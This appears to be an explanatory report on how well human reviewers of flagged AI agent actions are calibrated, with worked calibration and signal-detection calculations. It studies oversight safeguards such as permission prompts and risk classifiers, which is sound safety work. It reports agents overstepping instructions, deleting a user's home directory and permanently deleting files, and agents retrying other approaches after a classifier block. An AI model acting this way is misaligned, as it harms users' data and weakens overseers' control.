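# Calibration of human reviewers who approve or reject flagged AI actions

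## What reviewers of AI actions decide, and what calibration means

An AI agent is a software system in which a language model works through a task by taking actions, such as running commands, editing files, sending messages or spending money. Some of these actions do irreversible damage, so many agents pause before certain steps until a person, called the reviewer, approves or rejects them. An action awaiting this decision is called a flagged action. Calibration is how closely a reviewer's confidence matches their accuracy. A well-calibrated reviewer is right about 80% of the time when they feel 80% sure, and the same is true at 60% or 95%.

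Calibration matters to anyone who relies on human approval as a safeguard. A reviewer who knows that a case is beyond them can open the files, ask a colleague or refuse, while one who is wrongly sure decides without checking. With most agents, the reviewer is the user, not a specialist in reviewing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) points out that users have to pursue their own goal while also granting permissions, judging the agent's choices and foreseeing the possible consequences.

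### From proposal to click

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to tidy up a project folder. The agent proposes the command `find . -name '*.tmp' -delete`, which deletes every file in the folder and its subfolders whose name ends in ".tmp". Before the command runs, the software around the model (the harness) checks it against a set of rules. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a plain file search runs without a prompt, but a search with `-delete` triggers one in Manual mode, the setting in which a person decides. The agent then stops, and the developer sees a short description of the step, the command, a line stating that it requires approval, and a question asking whether to proceed.

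A typical prompt in Claude Code lets the user approve once, approve and stop further prompts for similar commands, approve and hand later decisions to an automatic reviewer, or refuse. If the user refuses with a comment, the agent receives the comment as a reason and continues, whereas a bare "No" normally ends its turn. One click can therefore decide a single action or a whole class of future ones. From here on, "decision" means the decision about a single action, because calibration is easiest to define for that case.

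At this point the developer knows the command but not the list of files. A ".tmp" file may be scratch output or the only copy of something. Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of agents misusing files and counted 31 in which an uninformative approval prompt played a part. In one of the 290 cases, an agent tried to delete a file named "~" but deleted the user's home directory, because the command line reads "~" as that directory. To catch such a mistake at a prompt, a reviewer would have to notice a missing escape character.

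In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked software practitioners how they handle these requests. Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. For deletion, 69.2% said they were less likely to allow it than other actions, and 23.4% said they would never allow it. One interviewee asks the agent to explain a proposed deletion and, if the reason is sound, prefers to delete by hand. These habits are self-reported, and the survey did not measure how often people's decisions were right or how sure they felt about each one.

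### Fixed rules and risk classifiers

The prompt in the example comes from a fixed rule that matches a command's text against a pattern. No one had estimated how dangerous this particular deletion was. OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes a different kind of fixed rule for Codex, the company's coding agent. Codex runs inside a sandbox, a boundary that the operating system enforces. In the preset that OpenAI recommends for version-controlled projects, Codex can edit files and run commands in the project folder without asking, but needs approval to edit files elsewhere or use the network. Codex would therefore run the same `.tmp` deletion without a prompt, but would have to wait for approval to fetch a harmless web page.

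A risk classifier is a second model that estimates whether an action could do harm or goes beyond what the user asked for. Claude Code has one, and in recent versions it is the default reviewer for sessions in a terminal or the VS Code editor. Fixed rules still apply, so users can require their own approval for every `git push`. The classifier's default block list includes irreversibly destroying files that existed before the session, which might well cover the `.tmp` deletion unless the developer had named those files.

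Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives error rates for an earlier version of auto mode. The classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in a sample of 10,000 real ones, and let through 17% of 52 real actions in which an agent had overstepped its instructions. The second sample is small, but on these figures a block by the classifier is some evidence of danger, whereas a match with a fixed pattern may be almost none.

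Most of what a classifier blocks never reaches a person. In Claude Code, the agent receives the reason for the block and tries another approach, and Claude Code resumes prompting the user only after three blocks in a row or twenty in total. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, illustrate the effect with 10,000 actions by Codex inside OpenAI. Of these, 720 crossed the sandbox boundary, and each would have interrupted someone under manual approval. The automatic reviewer approved 713 and denied 7. The agent found a safer alternative in 4 of the 7 cases, which left 3 for the user. There is no reason to assume that a person who is well calibrated on 720 mostly mundane requests would also be well calibrated on 3 hard ones.

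Products differ in which of these jobs they give the user. Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, examined five commercial agents in May and June 2026. ChatGPT's chat mode required explicit approval for every action that had a permission attached, and they found no way to turn this off. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail without asking. The Claude chatbot had a setting called "Needs approval", but under it the chatbot created an email draft without a prompt, apparently because an automatic reviewer had inferred permission from the request. Codex sent approval requests to the user unless the user switched on automatic review. Someone who uses several agents may therefore have a poor idea of which actions they will be asked to decide on.

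### Approval before, review after

The decision can also come after the action. Claude Code has a mode that lets edits and simple deletions inside the project folder go ahead, so the user can review the changes later. When a security tool at OpenAI flags unusual Codex activity, an AI triage agent goes through the logs and the security team reviews its analysis. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 52.3% said they check the result once the agent has finished. Logging the agent's actions along the way seems to be less common. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) found that only 20% of the developers it surveyed logged or audited agent actions.

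Reviewing afterwards lets the reviewer judge an action's effects instead of guessing them from a command, but a rejection can then only try to undo those effects. Among the reports in which Zhong and colleagues could tell whether the user recovered the data, 40% involved at least some permanent loss. Their remedy is a filesystem that holds the agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them, so the reviewer can see which files would be deleted while they still exist. This works for deletions but can't undo a password leak, so their design still asks for permission before the agent reads sensitive files.

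### The four outcomes

However the action reached the reviewer, the decision has four possible outcomes. If the ".tmp" files were scratch output, approving is a correct approval and refusing is a false rejection, which wastes some time and may try the developer's patience with the agent. If one of the files was the only copy of a week's measurements, approving is a miss and refusing is a correct rejection.

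An experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) shows all four. Participants without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through a scripted day of 18 actions. The day's tasks required 11 of them, and the other 7 went beyond what the user had asked for. In one condition, 34 people had to allow or deny every action. They approved 96 of 238 overreaching actions, a miss rate of 40.3%. They approved 94.1% of the required actions, which means about 22 false rejections in 374 decisions. One of the overreaching actions was the permanent deletion of an old work timesheet, and 12 of the 34 people approved it.

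Some of those 96 approvals may not have been mistakes. Yan marked an action as overreach if the assigned tasks did not require it, and 30 of the 34 participants let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, perhaps because they were glad of the help. If the phone call is excluded, the miss rate falls to 32%.

### Accurate, calibrated, cautious

Confidence here means the probability a reviewer assigns to their decision being correct. Suppose a reviewer marks 50 decisions as "80% sure". If 40 of them turn out right, the reviewer is calibrated at that level. If only 30 do, the reviewer is overconfident, and if 47 do, underconfident. A single decision can't show whether a reviewer is calibrated, because even a calibrated reviewer should be wrong on one in five decisions marked 80%.

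Calibration is different from accuracy. A reviewer who is right 95% of the time but always says "70%" is very accurate and badly calibrated. The opposite case, a well-calibrated reviewer who still misses many bad actions, is more worrying, and Yan's numbers can illustrate it. Across all decisions in that condition, participants were right in about 494 of 612, or 81%. Yan did not ask how sure they were of each decision, so the experiment has no calibration result. But if every participant had said "80% sure" after every click, the group would have been almost perfectly calibrated and would still have let through two in five of the actions they were there to stop. Saying 80% every time matches the average but doesn't show which decisions are wrong. For that, confidence has to be higher on right decisions than on wrong ones, which is a separate quality called confidence discrimination.

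Caution is a separate property that concerns how much evidence of harm a reviewer needs before rejecting an action. Someone who rejected all 18 actions in Yan's simulated day would have had no misses, 11 false rejections and a score of 39%. More moderate caution can be sensible. A developer who thinks there is a 20% chance that the ".tmp" files matter, and knows there is no backup, can reasonably refuse while being only 20% confident that refusing is the correct answer, because the files are probably worthless. A questionnaire whose confidence scale starts at 50% cannot record that level of confidence.

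Few studies have directly measured people's confidence when they work with agents. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people worked on programming tasks in which the code contained hidden defects. The share who caught the defect ranged from 8% to 75% depending on the task, while average confidence stayed between 3.83 and 4.50 on a five-point scale. This suggests that confidence tracked success poorly, but it isn't strictly a measure of calibration, because a rating of 4 out of 5 is not a claim to be right 80% of the time.

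### Evidence from other kinds of review

Direct evidence is scarce, so it makes sense to look at people who have been making similar decisions for longer. Hospital ordering software shows an alert when, for instance, a doctor prescribes a drug that interacts badly with one the patient already takes. The doctor must go ahead with the order or withdraw it, often in the middle of other work, much like a developer using an agent. One difference is that the doctor is reconsidering their own decision, whereas the agent's user is judging a step that a machine chose.

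In content moderation, a classifier or a user flags a post, and a moderator keeps it up or takes it down. This screening resembles the way classifiers flag agent actions for human review. But moderators work from a written policy, and they usually review posts after they are published.

In experiments on AI-assisted decisions, a person receives an AI system's recommendation on a case, such as a diagnosis or a loan application, and makes the final decision. This literature bears on calibration most directly, because the researchers often know the right answer and can ask participants how confident they are. It is a weaker guide to overseeing agents, because the person typically checks one output at a time. Mitchell and colleagues stress that an agent's overseer faces many intermediate steps, produced faster than anyone can properly review them.

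Agent review also differs from all of these settings in how often reviewers lack context. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) argues that the information needed to judge an agent's action may not be in the action itself. Whether deleting the ".tmp" files is harmless could depend on whether the agent saved real data under a ".tmp" name twenty steps earlier. Doctors and moderators sometimes lack context too, but reviewers of agents routinely lack it when a prompt shows them one command at a time. If anything, results from the older settings may make reviewers of agents look better than they are.

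The vocabulary needs translating as well:

| Setting | Counts as approving | Counts as rejecting | A miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent | Letting the action run | Refusing it | A harmful action runs |
| Clinical alert | Overriding the alert | Accepting the alert and cancelling or changing the order | A harmful order goes ahead |
| Content moderation | Leaving the post up | Taking it down | A post that breaks the rules stays up |
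| AI-assisted decision | Following the recommendation | Deciding against it | The person follows a wrong recommendation |

The clinical row is easy to misread because a clinician who "accepts" an alert is rejecting the flagged order, and one who "overrides" it is approving the order. If a hospital reports that its doctors overrode 90 of 100 alerts, then in the terms used for agents, they approved 90 of 100 flagged actions. That rate alone doesn't show that they were careless, because it doesn't separate correct approvals from misses. If 85 of those 90 orders were safe, the doctors made 85 correct approvals and 5 misses.

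## How reviewer calibration is calculated

To calculate a reviewer's calibration, we need to know how sure the reviewer was of each decision and whether the decision was right. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point about language models, and their formulas also work for people. In practice, finding out whether a decision was right can be the hardest part. For the calculation, we assume that every decision has a reference answer, a judgement that marks it right or wrong.

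For example, a reviewer might decide on 200 flagged actions and state a confidence after each decision. The reviewer says "90% sure" 150 times and is right in 117 of them, then says "60% sure" for the other 50 and is right in 33. Overall, 150 of the 200 decisions are correct, or 75%.

### The calibration curve

A calibration curve plots the share of correct decisions at each level of confidence against the confidence itself. This reviewer's curve has only two points, with 78% of decisions correct at 90% confidence and 66% correct at 60%. Perfect calibration would put both points on the diagonal. The first is below it, which means the reviewer is overconfident when nearly sure, and the second is above it, which means they are slightly underconfident when in doubt.

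The evidence for underconfidence at 60% confidence is weaker than the evidence for overconfidence at 90%. A reviewer whose true success rate was exactly 60% would still get 33 or more decisions right out of 50 about a quarter of the time, so the underconfidence may be due to chance. The 12-point gap at 90% confidence is almost five standard errors, so chance is not a plausible explanation for it.

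The simplest summary of the curve is mean overconfidence, which is average confidence minus the share of decisions that were correct. Average confidence here is (150 × 0.90 + 50 × 0.60) / 200 = 0.825, so mean overconfidence is 0.825 − 0.75 = 0.075. This measure can hide miscalibration because opposite gaps cancel, so a reviewer who was 20 points overconfident on half the actions and 20 points underconfident on the other half would score zero.

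Expected calibration error avoids the cancelling by ignoring the direction of each gap:

Calibration error = Σ (nₖ / N) × |aₖ − fₖ|

Here nₖ is the number of decisions at confidence level k, N is the total number of decisions, fₖ is the stated confidence, and aₖ is the share correct at that level. For the example, this gives 0.75 × 0.12 + 0.25 × 0.06 = 0.105, so stated confidence differs from the share correct by an average of 10.5 percentage points.

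Reviewers report many different confidence levels, so analysts usually group them into bins, such as 80% to 90%. The result then depends partly on the choice of bins. According to *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), the usual calculation overstates the binned error, especially with few cases or many bins. For example, a perfectly calibrated reviewer who makes 20 decisions at 80% confidence will appear to be off by about 7 percentage points on average by chance alone, compared with about 2 points for 200 decisions. In the simulations in *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020), the number of bins that gave the least bias grew with the sample size. Comparing a reviewer who has made 100 decisions with one who has made 2,000 is therefore unfair to the first, unless the analyst draws equal samples or corrects for the bias.

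Resin (2026), in *Calibration in Context*, recommends isotonic regression to avoid having to choose bins. This method finds the best-fitting curve that never falls as confidence rises, and the curve's flat stretches serve as the bins. However, *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026) warns that such a fit can be too optimistic when there are few cases.

### The Brier score

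A reviewer can have a calibration error of zero without distinguishing likely mistakes from sound decisions. This would happen if the reviewer said "75% sure" all 200 times and was right in 75% of those decisions. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense make the same point about language models, as does *Know What You Don't Know* (2025). Calibration error can also improve while accuracy gets worse. In an image classification test with 100 categories, Resin reports that one recalibration method cut the average miscalibration of seven classifiers by more than 90%, while their accuracy fell from 77.5% to 48.3%.

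The Brier score is harder to fool. It is the average squared difference between stated confidence and what happened, where a correct decision counts as 1 and a wrong one as 0:

Brier score = (1 / N) × Σ (f − o)²

In this formula f is the confidence in a single decision and o is its outcome. Lower is better. A correct decision at 90% adds 0.01 to the sum and a wrong one adds 0.81. At 60% the amounts are 0.16 and 0.36. The reviewer's score is

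(117 × 0.01 + 33 × 0.81 + 33 × 0.16 + 17 × 0.36) / 200 = 0.1965

About two thirds of that total comes from the 33 decisions on which the reviewer was 90% sure and wrong.

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed how to split the score into three parts. Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, gives the formulas, which look like this when the thing forecast is the reviewer's own success:

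Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

Reliability = Σ (nₖ / N) × (fₖ − aₖ)²

Resolution = Σ (nₖ / N) × (aₖ − a)²

Uncertainty = a × (1 − a)

The letter a without a subscript is the share of all decisions that were correct, 0.75 in the example. Reliability is the squared version of calibration error, so a low value is good, despite the name. Here it is 0.75 × 0.12² + 0.25 × 0.06² = 0.0117. Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level differs from overall accuracy. It is 0.75 × 0.03² + 0.25 × 0.09² = 0.0027, which is small because decisions made at 90% confidence were not much more accurate than those made at 60%. Uncertainty is 0.75 × 0.25 = 0.1875, and the three parts combine to 0.0117 − 0.0027 + 0.1875 = 0.1965.

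Siegert's derivation lets us read the reliability and resolution terms as differences between Brier scores. The reviewer's stated confidences score 0.1965. Replacing each one with the accuracy that actually went with it, so that "90%" becomes 78% and "60%" becomes 66%, lowers the score to 0.1848. This improvement of 0.0117 is the reliability term. Replacing every stated confidence with the overall accuracy of 75% gives 0.1875, which is 0.0027 worse than the corrected score, and this difference is the resolution term. Since 0.1875 is still better than 0.1965, someone who took the reviewer's statements at face value would have done better, by this measure, to ignore them and assume 75% every time.

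Siegert also explains why the three parts sometimes don't add up to the Brier score in published work. When a bin contains different confidence values and the analyst replaces them with their average, the parts add up to the Brier score of the averaged values, which can differ from that of the original values.

A reviewer's accuracy determines a, and therefore the uncertainty term, whereas a weather forecaster doesn't influence whether it rains. The term is 0.1875 at 75% accuracy and 0.0475 at 95%. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* compares the parts of the score only within one dataset, because the uncertainty term changes between datasets. Using the same dataset isn't enough with reviewers, since two people who judge the same 200 actions will have different uncertainty terms if one is more accurate. The reviewer with the lower Brier score may be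 more accurate without being better calibrated.

### Separating right decisions from wrong ones

The usual measure of confidence discrimination is the area under the ROC curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen correct decision by the reviewer carried higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means that confidence is no better than chance at distinguishing correct decisions from wrong ones, and 1 means that every correct decision had higher confidence than every wrong one.

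Pairing each of the 150 correct decisions with each of the 50 wrong ones gives 7,500 pairs. The correct decision has the higher confidence in 1,989 pairs, the wrong one has it in 1,089, and 4,422 are ties. Each tie counts as half, so the area under the ROC curve is (1,989 + 2,211) / 7,500 = 0.56, only slightly better than the 0.5 expected from chance.

The curve plots the share of correct decisions above a given confidence level against the share of wrong decisions above it. This reviewer was "90% sure" on 78% of the correct decisions and 66% of the wrong ones, which gives the curve its only point between its two ends. Psychologists call it a type 2 curve because it concerns whether the decision was right, not whether the action was harmful. *Measuring metacognitive performance* explains that a general preference for high or low confidence doesn't change the area under the curve.

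Fleming and Lau (2014), in *How to measure metacognition*, give an example of poor calibration with perfect discrimination. A person is right 60% of the time and reports 90% confidence after every correct answer and 80% after every error. Their average confidence is 86%, so they are overconfident by 26 points, but the area under the ROC curve is 1. A colleague who knew this pattern could find every mistake by rechecking the answers marked 80%.

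Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense consider this kind of measure less useful in deployment than calibration, because confidence scores can rank answers well without matching how often those answers are right. That may be right for someone who sees a single answer from a model, but it seems less convincing for an organisation with regular reviewers. A team can learn that a reviewer who says "90%" is right 78% of the time, and adjust for it. But if the reviewer is equally confident in right and wrong decisions, no adjustment to the scores will help the team tell them apart.

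### Detection ability and the threshold

The calculation so far counts all wrong decisions the same way. Suppose 20 of the 200 actions were harmful, and the reviewer rejected 12 of them along with 42 of the 180 harmless ones. The reviewer then made 50 wrong decisions, of which 8 were misses and 42 were false rejections.

Signal detection theory describes such results with two numbers. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Signal Detection Theory* explains, accuracy depends both on how well a person can tell two states of the world apart and on how cautiously they set their criterion for responding. The standard model supposes that every action leaves the reviewer with an impression of danger, stronger on average for harmful actions than for harmless ones. Both kinds vary around their average in bell curves of equal width, and the reviewer rejects whatever exceeds a threshold. Detection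 ability, d′, is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

H is the share of harmful actions that the reviewer rejected, here 12/20 = 0.60, and F is the share of harmless actions that the reviewer rejected, here 42/180 = 0.233. The function z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. This gives d′ = 0.25 + 0.73 = 0.98 and c = 0.24. A positive c means the reviewer leans towards approving, and a negative c would mean they lean towards rejecting. *Calculation of signal detection theory measures* (Stanislaw and Todorov, 1999) is a standard guide to these calculations.

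The separation matters because a reviewer can catch more harm without getting better at recognising it. With the same d′, this person could catch 18 of the 20 harmful actions by lowering the threshold, but would then reject about 111 of the 180 harmless ones. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) apply the same formulas to people who check AI-written work for unsupported statements. They also count the true statements that people wrongly change, because a test that counted only the errors caught would give more suspicious people higher scores.

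Which threshold is best depends on the stakes. Peh and colleagues give the usual rule, which in the terms used here is

β* = (share harmless / share harmful) × (cost of a false rejection / cost of a miss)

Each cost is how much worse the wrong decision is than the right one for the same action. A reviewer following the rule rejects an action when the impression it makes is at least β* times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. In the equal-width model, the reviewer's actual β is e^(c × d′), or about 1.26. With nine harmless actions for every harmful one, that β is best for someone who considers a miss about seven times as bad as a false rejection. This reviewer is too lenient if a miss would be much worse than that, such as one that could wipe a production database.

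### When the counts are small

The formula for d′ breaks down if the reviewer rejects all of the harmful actions or none of them, because z is then infinite. Hautus (1995), in *Corrections for extreme proportions and their biasing effects*, compared two common remedies by simulation. One changes only the extreme shares, replacing 0 with 1/(2N), where N is the number of actions of that kind. The other, the log-linear rule, adds 0.5 to each of the four counts whatever they are:

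H = (harmful actions rejected + 0.5) / (harmful actions + 1)

F = (harmless actions rejected + 0.5) / (harmless actions + 1)

Peh and colleagues use the log-linear rule and recommend pooling several tests, since each contains only a few errors. For the reviewer above, the rule lowers d′ only slightly, from 0.98 to 0.96.

Adding 0.5 to each count can make d′ badly wrong when harmful actions are rare. Suppose a reviewer approves all 200 actions, 20 of which are harmful. This reviewer has not distinguished harmful from harmless actions at all, but the corrected rejection rates are 0.5/21 for harmful actions and 0.5/181 for harmless ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.79. The other rule, which replaces a rate of zero with 0.5 divided by the group size, gives 0.81. Both results are above zero because half a case is a larger share of 20 than of 180. Making the additions proportional to group size,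 with 0.1 added to each of the two harmful counts and 0.9 to each of the two harmless ones, gives a d′ of exactly zero. *Estimating sensitivity and bias in a yes/no task* compares a wider family of corrections and reports the smallest errors for two others, the "1/N" and the adaptive log-linear versions. Whatever the correction, anyone who publishes a d′ based on twenty harmful actions should print the four counts beside it.

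### Meta-d′

The area of 0.56 is ambiguous, and d′ can help interpret it. A low area may mean that the reviewer has poor insight into their own accuracy, or only that the actions were hard to judge. The more a reviewer has to guess, the less informative their confidence can be, because they can't know which guesses are right.

Meta-d′ puts confidence on the same scale as the decisions. It compares a real person with an ideal reviewer whose confidence depends only on how far an impression lies from the threshold. For each value of d′, the theory predicts how often the ideal reviewer would be highly confident when right and when wrong. Fleming and Lau describe meta-d′ as the d′ at which these predictions match the confidence the real person reported.

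The calculation is short if half of the 200 actions are harmful and the threshold is neutral. With the same 75% accuracy and confidence statements, d′ is 1.35. An ideal reviewer with that d′ who used the higher level of confidence for three quarters of all decisions would use it for 81% of the correct decisions and 57% of the wrong ones. The real reviewer used it for 78% and 66%. An ideal reviewer would produce those shares with a d′ of about 0.70, so meta-d′ is about 0.70. The ratio of meta-d′ to d′ is 0.52, which suggests that about half of the evidence used in the decisions was not reflected in the confidence statements.

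*A comprehensive assessment of current methods for measuring metacognition* (Rahnev, 2025) tested 17 such measures on large existing datasets. The participants made simple visual judgements, such as whether a display contained more X's or O's. Both the area and meta-d′ rose steeply when the task became easier, whereas the ratio hardly changed, and Rahnev still recommends the ratio as the default. With 50 decisions per person, scores from odd and even trials agreed poorly for all the measures, and Rahnev advises at least 100. Scores from different days agreed poorly even with 400 decisions. The ratio's reliability across days was 0.42, on a scale where 1 is perfect, so a ranking of reviewers based on it would largely reflect noise.

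Rahnev excluded participants who gave the same answer on more than 85% of trials or were more than 95% accurate, because their scores can be unstable. A reviewer who approves 19 of every 20 agent actions would be excluded under the first criterion. Meta-d′ may therefore be unusable for many real reviewers unless the organisation plants enough test cases with known answers in the queue.

### A calibrated reviewer who catches nothing

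A second reviewer might approve all 200 actions from the earlier example, 20 of which are harmful, and say "90% sure" each time. Since 180 of the actions are harmless, exactly 90% of these decisions would be correct.

| | Reviewer who rejects 54 actions | Reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 75% | 90% |
| Mean overconfidence | 0.075 | 0 |
| Calibration error | 0.105 | 0 |
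| Brier score | 0.1965 | 0.09 |
| Area for right against wrong | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Harmful actions caught | 12 of 20 | 0 of 20 |

The second reviewer is perfectly calibrated but contributes nothing to safety. This reviewer also scores better on accuracy and on the Brier score, even though the Brier score closes the loophole in calibration error. The Brier score measures how well a reviewer's confidence predicts whether their own decisions are correct, and correct decisions are easy to make and to predict when nearly everything in the queue is harmless.

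The area of 0.50 is a sign that something is wrong, but the area isn't a sufficient check either. Suppose the second reviewer still approved everything, but said "60% sure" for the 20 harmful actions and "90% sure" for the rest. The area would be 1, and all 20 harmful actions would run unless a colleague reviewed low-confidence approvals first. Finding out whether a reviewer stops harm requires counting misses, which d′ and c then help to explain.

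### Why approvals and rejections need separate curves

The single calibration curve of the first reviewer, with its points at 78% and 66%, looks like a case of moderate overconfidence. But the same totals could arise as follows:

| Decision | Stated confidence | Decisions | Correct | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 90% | 116 | 110 | 95% |
| Approve | 60% | 30 | 28 | 93% |
| Reject | 60% | 20 | 5 | 25% |
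| Reject | 90% | 34 | 7 | 21% |

This reviewer is underconfident about approvals by 11 points on average and overconfident about rejections by 57. The pooled curve doesn't show either error because approvals outnumber rejections by almost three to one. A trainer who saw only that curve might tell the reviewer to be less confident about everything, which would make calibration on approvals worse.

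The reviewer's fault is being 90% sure that the rejections are correct. Their low accuracy alone may only reflect caution, as with the developer who refuses to delete files that are probably worthless. Converting each answer into a probability of harm makes the fault clearer. An approval at 90% confidence implies a 10% chance that the action is harmful, and a rejection at 90% implies a 90% chance. Going down the table, the implied chances of harm are 10%, 40%, 60% and 90%, while the actual shares of harmful actions are 5%, 7%, 25% and 21%, so the reviewer overestimates danger at every level. Asking directly for the probability of harm would have shown this without any conversion.

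Separate curves for approvals and rejections need reference answers for both kinds of decision, and ordinary records may supply them for only one. In *Knowing What You Know*, Sinha and Pandey (2026) analysed 541,621 reviews from an accounting service where bookkeepers check the categories an AI model gives to transactions. The bookkeepers confirmed 71% of the model's categories and corrected 29%. Sinha and Pandey scored a correction as successful if no other reviewer later overturned it, but had no such score for confirmations. Data like these could yield a curve for rejections at best, which would leave out misses, the errors that matter most for safety, because every miss is an approval.

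### Ratings instead of probabilities

Many studies ask participants to rate their confidence from 1 to 5. Fleming and Lau point out that these ratings can't be checked against the share of correct answers the way stated probabilities can.

One response is to rescale the ratings to run from 0 to 1, as *Beyond Confidence* (2026) does with language models' ratings of themselves before splitting the Brier score. The formulas can then be applied, but the choice of conversion can determine whether a reviewer appears underconfident or overconfident. Suppose a reviewer always answers "4" out of 5 and is right 78% of the time. If 1 means 0% and 5 means 100%, a 4 means 75%, and the reviewer is slightly underconfident. If the rating is divided by five, a 4 means 80%, and the reviewer is slightly overconfident. If 1 means 50% and 5 means 100%, a 4 means 87.5%, and the reviewer is overconfident by 9.5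 points.

In *Looks Fine to Me*, the programming experiment with hidden defects, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In the first round, they fixed 27.8% of the hidden defects and rated their confidence 4.17 out of 5 on average. Under the three conversions from ratings to probabilities, they were overconfident by 51, 56 and 62 percentage points. This is strong evidence of overconfidence if participants meant anything like these probabilities, but we can't tell from the ratings how large it was.

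Any conversion that keeps higher ratings higher preserves their order, so the area and meta-d′ can still be calculated. Both measures lose some information on a coarse scale, because more pairs of ratings are tied. Comparing people is riskier, since one person may give a 4 where another would give a 5. *Looks Fine to Me* reports a related problem with ratings of thoroughness. When participants rated themselves as more thorough than usual, they had generally spent longer on the task, but people who gave high ratings in general did not reliably check more than people who gave low ones.

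Sinha and Pandey inferred reviewers' confidence from their behaviour, chiefly fast decisions and few self-corrections, without asking them to rate it. Among reviewers who rarely revised their own decisions, those whose corrections mostly survived averaged 70.1 on the behavioural score. The others, whose corrections survived only 5.2% of the time, averaged 76.2. A fast decision can come from an expert who has recognised the case or from someone who hasn't read it, and under this method reviewers don't state a probability that anyone could check.

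## How anyone can tell whether a decision was correct

The reference answers that calibration depends on are often missing, and where they exist they usually come from another fallible person.

### The one-sided record

Suppose the developer refuses to let the agent delete the ".tmp" files. Nobody then learns whether deleting them would have done any damage. If the developer approves, the deletion has consequences, but someone still has to notice them. If one of the files held measurements, someone might discover the loss that afternoon, in six months or never.

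A bank learns whether an applicant repays only if it makes the loan, as *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020) explains. Statisticians call this the selective labels problem. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes the same problem in bail decisions, since a court that detains a defendant never finds out what that person would have done if released. *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions* (D'Amour, 2025) points out that evaluation data come from the decision system that the evaluators hope to improve.

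Decisions are harder to check in agent review than in lending, because a bank eventually learns whether nearly every loan it makes is repaid, while harm from an approved action may go undiscovered. The reviewer in the earlier example approved 146 actions, 8 of them harmful. If only half of those 8 are discovered, the approvals will look 97% correct when the true figure is 95%. The 54 rejected actions will have no outcomes, so the record won't show that 42 of the rejections were wrong, or that the reviewer's main fault was overconfidence about rejections.

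When several people share a queue, a lenient reviewer will approve some actions that a strict one would have rejected, and the results give some evidence of how good the strict reviewer's rejections are. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) builds a statistical method on such differences, but describes the assumptions needed for an exact answer as too strong. The method doesn't help when each user reviews only their own agent. Unlike courts, software teams can run a rejected command on a copy of the project and look at the result. This works for a deletion but not for an email or a payment.

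*From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists content moderation among the fields with selective labels. Moderation has an advantage over the others because the text of a removed post still exists, so the platform can ask someone to read it again. Much of the best evidence on reference answers therefore comes from moderation.

### Later outcomes

*Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) argues that a good outcome is not the same as a good decision, because outcomes depend partly on luck and on facts the decision-maker didn't have. This is a problem for using damage as the reference answer, even though it looks like the most objective one available. Judging by damage alone would count a developer as right for approving a deletion without reading it if nothing was lost, and as wrong for approving one after checking every file if an unforeseeable bug then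 broke something.

Luck is a serious objection to judging a single decision by its outcome, but it matters less for calibration. A reviewer who says "90%" is already allowing for bad luck one time in ten, and over several hundred decisions the luck should roughly even out. Undetected harm does not even out, because some kinds are harder to notice than others. People notice a deleted database within minutes, whereas a leaked password may go unnoticed until someone uses it. Outcome records therefore make reviewers who miss the less noticeable kinds of harm look better than they are.

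Outcome records also don't always show who took an action. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (Tonneau, Thurgood and colleagues, 2026) sampled 540,000 tweets from a single day in September 2022 and checked five months later which were still online. By then, 20.4% of the hateful tweets were gone, but Twitter's data did not distinguish tweets the platform had deleted from tweets users had deleted themselves. Only account suspensions were certainly the platform's doing, and those accounted for 8.6%.

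### Second reviewers

When no outcome shows whether a decision was correct, the obvious substitute is a second opinion. Koshy, Choi and colleagues (2024), writing about *Venire*, a system that sends contentious Reddit cases to a panel, knew of only two earlier studies that had directly measured how often moderators disagree. Two moderators judging the same comment disagreed 23% of the time in one study and 13% in the other (*Venire*'s introduction gives 16%). The new judgements differed from the forums' original decisions 28% and 26% of the time, respectively.

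If each comment has a right answer, one of the two moderators is wrong whenever they disagree, so a disagreement rate of 23% implies an average error rate of at least 11.5%. The error rate could be higher, because both moderators can also agree on the wrong answer.

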